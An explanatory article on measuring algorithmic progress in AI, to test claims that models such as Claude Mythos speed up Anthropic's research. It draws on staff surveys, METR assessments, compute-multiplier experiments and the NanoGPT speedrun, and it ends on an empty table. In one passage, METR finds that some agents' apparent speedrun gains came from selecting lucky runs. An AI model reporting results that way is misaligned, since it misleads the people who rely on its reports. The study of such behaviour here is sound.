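# Measuring a Developer's Rate of Algorithmic Progress to Check Claims That AI Speeds Up Its Research

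## What is claimed and what an outcome measure would check

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in architectures, training methods and data that produces a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Researchers at the large AI developers spend much of their time on it, and the developers now say their own models speed up this research by writing code and running experiments. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated their own gain at about twofold at the start of 2026 and about fourfold in March. By autumn, some of them spoke of a twelvefold gain.

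These are people's estimates of their own work. Someone outside the company mostly wants to know whether its models improve faster as a result, and the answer could be no even if every estimate were honest. A team might write four times as much software while its models improve at the old pace, because the extra software matters little or because experiments are still limited by the same supply of chips. Checking this requires an outcome measure, which measures what the research achieved rather than the effort, tools or opinions that went into it. The answer also matters because AI that speeds up the development of better AI could lead to compounding gains, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for that kind of acceleration.

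### From assistance to capability

When a researcher gives coding work to an AI agent, that help can improve a finished model only if it first produces labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises the useful work done by the same research staff. The extra work then has to lead to more completed experiments, because an idea is of little use until someone has trained a model with it and checked the result. Algorithmic progress requires some of those experiments to succeed and their results to hold up in a large model. Capability growth comes last, and it also depends on how much computing power the developer uses in the next training run.

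A large gain in code output can mean a smaller gain in research labour. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, illustrated this with Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per contributor. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the other half of the work gets no faster, then under a standard economic model of production, the labour uplift is 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, with a note that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

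The next loss comes from experiment compute, which is the compute a developer spends on testing ideas rather than on final training runs or serving customers. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes labour and experiment compute as limiting each other, because researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and compute is idle without ideas worth running. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on their work, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

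Ryan Greenblatt proposed a rough formula for this step in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay of April 2026:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents describe how much each input matters. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of 2^0.55, about 1.46. If labour rises by Kwa's factor of 2.8 and experiment compute stays the same, algorithmic progress runs about 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt also estimates that algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the remaining third. AI assistance to researchers does not speed up that third, so overall progress runs only about 1.5 times as fast, even though code output rose eightfold and no one exaggerated any of the figures.

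Some of the loss is hard to put in a formula. Anthropic described one source of it in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on tests and risks published with the model. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

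### Effective compute

Measuring how fast a developer's models are improving, and how much of the improvement comes from research, requires a common unit for better methods and bigger training runs. The usual unit is compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some test score and a new method needs half that, the new method has a compute multiplier of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute multipliers since a reference date. It is roughly the training compute the developer would have needed to build today's model with the methods of the reference date.

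With E for effective compute, C for training compute and M for the accumulated multipliers,

E = C × M, and therefore log E = log C + log M.

When growth is measured in logarithms, the growth of effective compute over any period equals the growth of training compute plus the growth of compute multipliers. These quantities grow by factors, so "twice as fast" means doubling the logarithm of the yearly factor, which squares the factor itself.

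This example uses invented numbers and measures growth in triplings (logarithms to base 3). Suppose a developer's training compute triples in a year (one tripling) and its new methods are worth a compute multiplier of nine (two triplings). Effective compute then grows by three triplings, or 27-fold. If AI assistance doubles the rate of algorithmic progress while training compute grows as before, the year's methods are worth four triplings, a multiplier of 81, and effective compute grows by five triplings, or 243-fold. Algorithmic progress is twice as fast, but effective compute grows only about 1.67 times as fast. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, by six triplings a year, the methods would have to supply five of them, which is 2.5 times their old rate. Ajeya Cotra (2026) similarly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if better methods alone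 double the pace of capability growth, compute multipliers must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

Suppose the same developer gets no help from AI but buys more chips, so that its training compute grows ninefold. By the identity, effective compute then grows by four triplings instead of three, and the developer's models improve a third faster. An outsider who looks only at the models might credit the researchers' new AI tools. Separating the two sources of growth requires knowing C or measuring M directly. Even if M grows faster, AI may not be the cause, since a developer can also find improvements faster by hiring more researchers or giving them more compute for experiments.

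### What Anthropic's staff have reported

The earliest figures come from very few people. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a median gain of about 2x among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, with a mean above 3x. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, sixteen staff gave estimates from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or 2x again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much lower figure on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, putting the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. The two figures need not conflict, since doubling one person's output on some tasks can easily raise the whole enterprise's output by only a fifth.

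The fourfold claim comes from Anthropic's survey of technical staff on their productivity with Mythos Preview "relative to zero AI assistance". Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". (A geometric mean gives very large answers less weight than an ordinary average does.) Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience of the model. It also said that productivity does not carry over one for one into research progress, and put its overall progress multiplier below 2×. Staff also did not mean that the model could do their jobs; in a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

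*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, describes a March poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around 4x as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower". In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

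On 6 November 2026, Cotra mentioned informal self-reports from Anthropic staff of about 12x from the company's internal models, triple the earlier number. This figure is less well supported than the earlier ones because there is no published question, sample or spread of answers.

### Speed and value

A person who says "AI makes me three times as productive" may mean that today's tasks would have taken three times as long without AI, or that their work is worth three times as much to their team or employer as what they would have produced without it. Speed is easier to think about than value, but value is more closely tied to research progress.

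METR asked 349 technical workers both questions between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median speed gain they reported was 3x. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. In response to one of these questions, respondents estimated that their value gain had been 1.3x in March 2025 and forecast that it would be 2.5x in March 2027.

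One would expect the gap between 3x and 2x or less if AI changes which tasks people take on. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The job might take a week by hand and perhaps an hour with AI, so the speed gain is enormous. But without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and lost little, because it wasn't important to the project. Doing more tasks like this raises the average speed gain while adding little value. The speed gain can also understate the value AI adds, because it leaves out valuable work that was impossible before.

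The difference matters for Anthropic's surveys. METR guesses that the company's respondents have tended to think of the tasks they do now, which would inflate their answers. The March poll referred to projects that people would have worked on regardless, apparently to rule this out, and the wording probably helps. But answers could still be inflated, because someone can work on the same project as before and fill it with tasks that only AI made worth doing. Anthropic describes staff using Claude for exploratory tooling and long-deferred cleanup that would otherwise not have happened.

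METR has reasons to doubt the answers to its own survey. Two of the value questions should have given nearly the same result but did not. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in a 2025 METR trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey cited there gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

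A log of the work, like a self-report, can measure speed but miss value. In an exploratory analysis of 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and compared that with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures cover only AI-assisted tasks and do not show how many of those tasks anyone would have done without AI.

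### What a true fourfold gain would do

Greenblatt wrote the essay in reply to the fourfold claim, and first objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the claim meant. Greenblatt offers a strict version, "serial labour acceleration". This is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The standard is demanding. Having X times as many employees would be worth much less, because people have to coordinate and some work cannot be done in parallel. Making people X times faster at last week's tasks is also a weaker claim, because speed on tasks is not the same as value.

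Under the strict reading, the claim has a consequence that one could look for. Labour that is four times as fast, with experiment compute unchanged, makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. Counting the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, AI progress as a whole goes about 1.75 times as fast. In the example with triplings, the developer whose effective compute had been growing 27-fold a year would now see growth of roughly 320-fold. A change of that size ought to show in the models before long. Greenblatt thought a true 4x very unlikely and guessed about 1.55x for Mythos Preview, which would bring the yearly growth to only about 49-fold. Here is what the same arithmetic makes of the other figures in circulation:

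| Serial labour acceleration | Source of the figure | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| 4x | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | Greenblatt's requirement for a doubling | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 12x | Anthropic staff, informally, autumn 2026 | 3.9x | 2.9x |

Anthropic's arithmetic makes progress far less sensitive to labour. The Mythos Preview card estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical and asked the company to publish the model behind the estimate or have outsiders review it. The dispute is over the labour exponent. If training compute keeps its one-third share, 40x yields only a doubling when the exponent is about 0.25, and a true 4x would then speed up overall progress by less than 1.3x.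 Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which means a true 4x would speed up progress by between about 1.3x and 2.1x. At the bottom of that range, the ordinary irregularity of model releases could mask the effect of a fourfold gain in labour.

The average speedup in a survey of employees can also overstate how much faster the organisation moves. Even if most employees really do work four times as fast, if every result has to pass through one slow step, such as review by a few senior people, the organisation moves at about the speed of that step. A company can move people and money towards the slow step, so the limit is not permanent, but it may last for much of the time that an outsider is trying to detect a change.

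The outcome was higher than Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's capability growth had recently been about twice its earlier rate, and that AI was probably the main cause.

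Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, then worked backwards from the outcome to estimate the labour uplift. To double overall growth, compute multipliers would have to grow about two to three times as fast, and if labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift must be about the square of that, between 4x and 9x. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Greenblatt's formula leaves this effect out. After including it, Cotra arrives at perhaps 10x, and remarks how well this fits the 12x that staff report. The fit is weak support at best, because squaring an uncertain number gives a very uncertain one, and Cotra allows that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing as before. Tadepalli objects that a company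 whose researchers had become so much more productive would have strong reason to give them more compute too, and then a smaller labour uplift would account for the same doubling.

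## Measuring compute savings by retraining old and new methods

Cotra had to infer the growth of Anthropic's compute multipliers from how fast its models improved. A developer can measure that growth more directly because it still has last year's training recipe (the architecture, training procedure and data). It can train models with the old and new recipes and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Bigger training runs can't distort the result, because the comparison counts the operations each recipe uses.

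The developer first chooses a performance target, which for language models is usually a value of the loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. It falls smoothly with compute even in tiny models, whereas small models do little better than guessing on many benchmarks.

Training frontier-sized models to compare recipes would take far too much compute, so the developer trains a series of small models with each recipe, perhaps at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. At each compute budget, it has to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text, and the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Unless it tunes both recipes with equal care, the new one may look better only because its designers tuned it more.

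The next step is to fit a curve through each set of results. Loss tends to follow a power law in compute:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

Here L₀ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, and α determines how steeply the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. On a chart of loss against compute, a horizontal line at the target loss crosses both recipes' curves. The compute multiplier is the compute at the old recipe's crossing divided by the compute at the new recipe's crossing.

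Suppose the old recipe's curve reaches the target at 10^24 FLOP and the new one's at 4 × 10^23. The multiplier is 10^24 / (4 × 10^23) = 2.5. If the developer took six months to get from one recipe to the other, the annual rate is 2.5^2 = 6.25x. If it took two years, the annual rate is about 1.6x. To check a claimed speed-up, the developer repeats the comparison for an earlier pair of recipes. If the multiplier was 2.5 over the latest six months and 1.6 over the six months before, the pace has roughly doubled, because the logarithm of 2.5 is about 1.95 times the logarithm of 1.6.

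The curves are shallow, so small errors in the loss change the answer a lot. With an α of 0.1, a multiplier of 2.5 means the new recipe's loss above the floor is only about 9% lower at equal compute. A 1% error in that part of the loss shifts the multiplier by about 10% and the annual rate in the example by about 22%.

Outsiders can't run this comparison on a company's models because the recipes are secret. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to start tracking how much AI automates their research and how that affects AI progress, perhaps sharing some figures only with auditors or officials. The published evidence comes from public recipes, mostly at small scale.

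### Image recognition and compute-equivalent gain

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image recognition while at OpenAI. Their target was the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of later networks until each matched that score, and counted the operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as many operations. Over seven years, that is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year.

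Hernandez and Brown trained every network at full size, so their result involves no extrapolation. But it still depended on choices that have little to do with progress. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and they calculate that the gain would have been 30x if training had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule by which the learning rate falls in the newer networks. This hardly changed final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. At a doubling every 16 months, that equals 16 to 32 months of progress.

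Many improvements come after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason step by step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts such gains on the same scale using the "compute-equivalent gain". To calculate it, researchers test a model trained with compute C, both with and without the enhancement. They then estimate the training compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model's score. The gain is C′/C.

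Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the compute gain on those benchmarks is more than 20-fold.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
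|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and search (Toolformer) | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | above 9 on many benchmarks | 10x |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200x |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | unchanged |

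Measured progress depends heavily on the benchmark. The InstructGPT row shows a very large gain on instruction-following and none on the other benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra training usually helps with a much wider range of tasks.

### An advantage that grows with compute

A regression over many published language models had suggested that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without particular inventions to find out which were responsible for the gain.

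They began with ablations, experiments that take out one component and measure the damage. The starting point was a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, with only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They swapped one component at a time for an older design, retuned the learning rate and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest value that every variant could manage. Most of the savings were small:

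- Normalising signals before each layer of the network rather than after it saved a factor of 1.87.
- The AdamW optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes of parameters, saved 1.87x over plain gradient descent. A later revision of the paper lowers this to 1.67x.
- Rotary encodings, a newer way of telling the model where each token stands, saved 1.44x over the original transformer's method.
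- A newer activation function saved 1.17x, and no learning-rate schedule beat another by more than 5%.

Together, these innovations gave compute savings of less than 10x. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other papers that the untested innovations contribute a further factor of less than 10, so the total is below 100x, far short of 22,000x.

Their second set of experiments explains most of the gap. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. At a loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. At a loss of 4.4, which takes the transformer about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much. (In the revision, the two figures are 7.9x and 29x.) By contrast, an old-style transformer and a modern one improved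 with compute at nearly the same rate.

The power law shows why. If the two recipes have the same floor, setting their losses equal gives a multiplier of

M(C) = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where C is the compute spent on the new recipe. When both curves are equally steep, the last exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. When the new recipe's curve is steeper, the saving grows with compute. In the first version's results it grew by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase.

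Gundlach and colleagues found one other strongly scale-dependent change, by calculation rather than by training. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more text. The "Chinchilla" study corrected the balance in 2022, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of nearly 10 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the scale that Gundlach and colleagues take as the frontier of 2025. Extrapolated to that scale, all the changes together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 21,400 relative to the LSTM, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of this on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, they estimate a gain of 6,930x (2.23x a year), within a factor of about three of the regression estimate.

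I trust the direction of this result more than its size, because frontier training runs use something like a million times as much compute as the largest runs here, and a slight error in either slope would compound when extrapolated that far.

Gundlach and colleagues also concede that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture changes the slope.

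Because compute savings can depend on scale, a rate of algorithmic progress is only well defined for a stated compute budget and reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute and no new ideas. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against a plainer transformer, because its advantage over that model stays at 2x.

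This could produce a false speed-up. If the same developer doubled the pace at which its compute grew, its apparent progress against the LSTM would rise from 1.63x to about 2.66x a year, still without any new ideas. Comparing each recipe with its immediate predecessor at a stated budget removes most of this risk, as long as both are similar transformers. The opposite error is also possible. In a small-scale comparison, the transformer's gain would have been about 6x, so a developer that judges its ideas by small runs may undervalue the few that matter most.

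### Why separate savings do not multiply

Two improvements that save 2x and 3x separately may save less than 6x together. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of their transformer at once, it lost 1.33x in efficiency, but multiplying the losses from reverting each component separately predicted 3.55x. For the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one modern component therefore exaggerates its contribution. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four components were worth 2.7x together, much closer to the prediction.

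A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The newest text gave a 12.0x compute saving over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7x. Multiplying these would give about 44x, but the joint improvement was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, but they tested this on benchmark scores, where the effects nearly add up, and that does not imply that the compute savings multiply.

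A developer that keeps a list of accepted improvements and multiplies their separate savings will therefore tend to overstate its progress. AI agents could make the overstatement worse if they add many small changes to the list. Retraining models with the complete old and new recipes avoids the problem.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a version of this measurement. Entrants on the main track use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Timing stops when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Every record comes with a date and the code that achieved it.

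METR (2026) classified all 77 speedrun records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0x, and new inventions for 1.6x. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with what researchers already knew. Some inventions were also useful elsewhere. The Muon optimizer began in the speedrun and was later used to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

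The competition measures seconds, which can fall without any saving in operations. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Ten machine learning changes saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes, such as loading data in the background, saved about 9. Two analyses that METR cites estimate that FLOP efficiency has improved by about 1.6x to 1.7x a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019, close to Patel and Han's figure. The rate is faster when measured in dollars, because chips improve too. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training a model to GPT-2's level costs $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019, a fall of about 2.5x a year.

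The record time fell faster after March 2026. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gives the record as 214.2 seconds at the start of 2025, about 85.6 seconds in March 2026 and 39.9 seconds by late October. The speedup was roughly 2.2x a year in the first period and roughly 3.5x a year in the second, which is about 1.6 times as fast on a log scale. The dates alone can't show whether AI was the reason, because more people may have taken part or someone may have had a good idea.

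On 28 October, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, about a sixth of the previous record. The method retrieves hints from n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) and feeds them to the model. Including this record raises the annual rate since March from about 3.5x to more than 50x. It is unclear how much such hints would help a large model, which can memorise far more of these sequences on its own. In the essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's team calls the speedrun a useful small-scale model of algorithmic progress but warns that it misses scale-dependent effects and encourages benchmark-specific tricks.

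### What AI agents have contributed to the speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 existing records, starting each time from the previous record's code. Between late 2025 and early 2026, agents began contributing to new records. METR counted four that name an AI agent alongside a human contributor. One agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent human records looked similar. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the agents' successes or how much compute the agents used. According to a post collected by Backlist (2026), an AI research system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026, a 3% improvement.

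Longer trials use a separate track that fixes the model and the data and counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving two coding agents about two weeks and some 14,000 chip-hours. After about 10,000 runs, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on methods people had published, and staff intervened about 100 times. When the agents were required to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

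For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, Prime Intellect then removed the help and did 153 runs with 18 models, without internet access. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days and closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Measured in steps, Fable 5's improvement is a multiplier of about 1.21, compared with 1.27 for the human record. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they repeated borderline experiments and retested old ideas when the recipe changed.

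METR (2026) also examined whether such work is worth its cost. In July, it interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement on the main track. It then ran agents from the March record and looked for the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It put that budget between zero and $3,000, and $3,000 of human labour buys only about a 1.2% improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran the final code, because the agents had selected lucky runs.

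METR concluded that agents working alone had no dramatic effect on this problem, but left open that they might greatly speed up people who work with them. Fable 5's later result suggests that the conclusion about agents working alone may soon be out of date. None of these trials measured how much agents speed up the people working with them, which is closer to what Anthropic's staff say about their own work.

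### Gains that a fixed target misses

Comparisons that use loss are poorly suited to measuring improvements in data, because losses on different collections of text are not comparable. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data for this reason. Patel and Han avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and found that better text had saved more than three times as much compute as better model recipes. Using benchmarks added noise and favoured text that resembles the benchmark questions. Most of their collections also came from the same scrape of the web, so the study leaves out text written by experts or generated by models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, likewise suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data.

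A larger omission is reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years have come from it, but their experiment covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning is also hard to test on tiny models, since Davidson and colleagues observed that enhancements after pretraining often work only once a model is large enough. If AI greatly sped up a developer's progress in reinforcement learning but not in pretraining, a comparison by loss would therefore show no speed-up.

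Some methods save training compute by using more compute when the model runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is equivalent to about a 10x increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models also use much more compute per answer. A measure that counts only training compute ignores this, so a fair comparison has to fix the compute per answer as well as the target.

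The method is least useful for measuring the largest advances. Both recipes must be able to reach the target, so the weaker one limits how demanding it can be, as it did when Gundlach and colleagues settled on a loss of 5.3. If the old recipe stops improving before it reaches the target, no amount of compute is enough and the multiplier is undefined. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they had measured. Patel and Han make a similar point about model design, which they think contributed mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that someone could train an LSTM of that size at all.

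## Estimating algorithmic progress from many models at once

Outsiders can't train models with a company's old recipes, but they can statistically compare the models that many developers have published. With a few hundred models, a regression can estimate both how much performance improves with scale and how much it improves from one year to the next at the same scale. Researchers use the second effect as their estimate of algorithmic progress.

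### The augmented scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the scaling law of the Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They added the date:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

- L is the model's loss on a test text, and E is the floor that no amount of scale removes.
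- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens of training text.
- A and B are constants that set how much loss comes from the model being too small and from the text being too short.
- α and β determine how fast those two losses shrink as N and D grow. (In the previous section, α referred to compute.)
- Y is the publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference year.
- α_year and β_year determine how fast the two losses shrink with the date alone, when N and D stay the same.

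The last two constants represent algorithmic progress. One year of progress reduces the text term by as much as multiplying D by e^(β_year/β) would. The time in which progress is worth a doubling of the training text is therefore

T_D = (β / β_year) × ln 2

and the doubling time for parameters, T_N, has the same form with α. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time for compute is

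T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

Suppose a fit gives β = 0.04 and β_year = 0.03. Algorithmic progress then has the same effect as doubling the training text every 11 months. If it also has the effect of doubling the parameters every 33 months, T_C is a little over 8 months. The compute needed to reach a given loss halves in the same time.

### What the 2024 study found

Ho and colleagues gathered data on more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. About 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had all the figures the equation needs. They measured performance as the loss on two sets of Wikipedia text and on the older Penn Treebank collection. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted the performance of held-out models about as well as any and had fewer constants to fit.

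They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. That is a reduction of about 2.8x per year, with a range of 1.5x to 64x. Their preferred version of the equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3). The March 2024 preprint has a narrower range, roughly 5 to 14 months.

The study also divides the improvement between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%. The algorithmic share was larger in the early years, falling from about 44% between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to about 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues offer these pairwise figures as illustrations because the figures are point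 estimates without uncertainty intervals.

The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach's team set out to explain also comes from this study's halving time, extrapolated over nine years. No two models in the data differ in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000.

The result most relevant to checking a claimed speed-up is a minor one from Ho and colleagues, who tested whether the pace of progress differed before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 produced a pronounced difference. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that the test was too weak to rule out a smaller one. A few models from one company over one year are certainly too little data to settle whether a smaller speed-up occurred, since 231 models from the whole field over twelve years were not enough.

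### Newer estimates

Loss on old text collections has become a poor guide to what current models can do, so later studies mostly use benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a capability index, a single score per model fitted to its results on many benchmarks. They relate a model's score to its training compute F by

score = k × ln F + b

where k is the gain in score from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k first, and only within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Public data were sufficient for three such families, all generations of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. With the average k of 0.168, they calculated b for every other model. At the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

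This figure depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 estimate less but found no good reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a simpler method and gets a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before. A weighted average of the lines gives 60× a year. The median, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, is 16×, according to Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the field. That review, written by Anson Ho, the lead author of both regression studies, also lists a statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that gives 3×. Ho's own best guess is 10× a year when all training is counted, including the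 stages after pretraining.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
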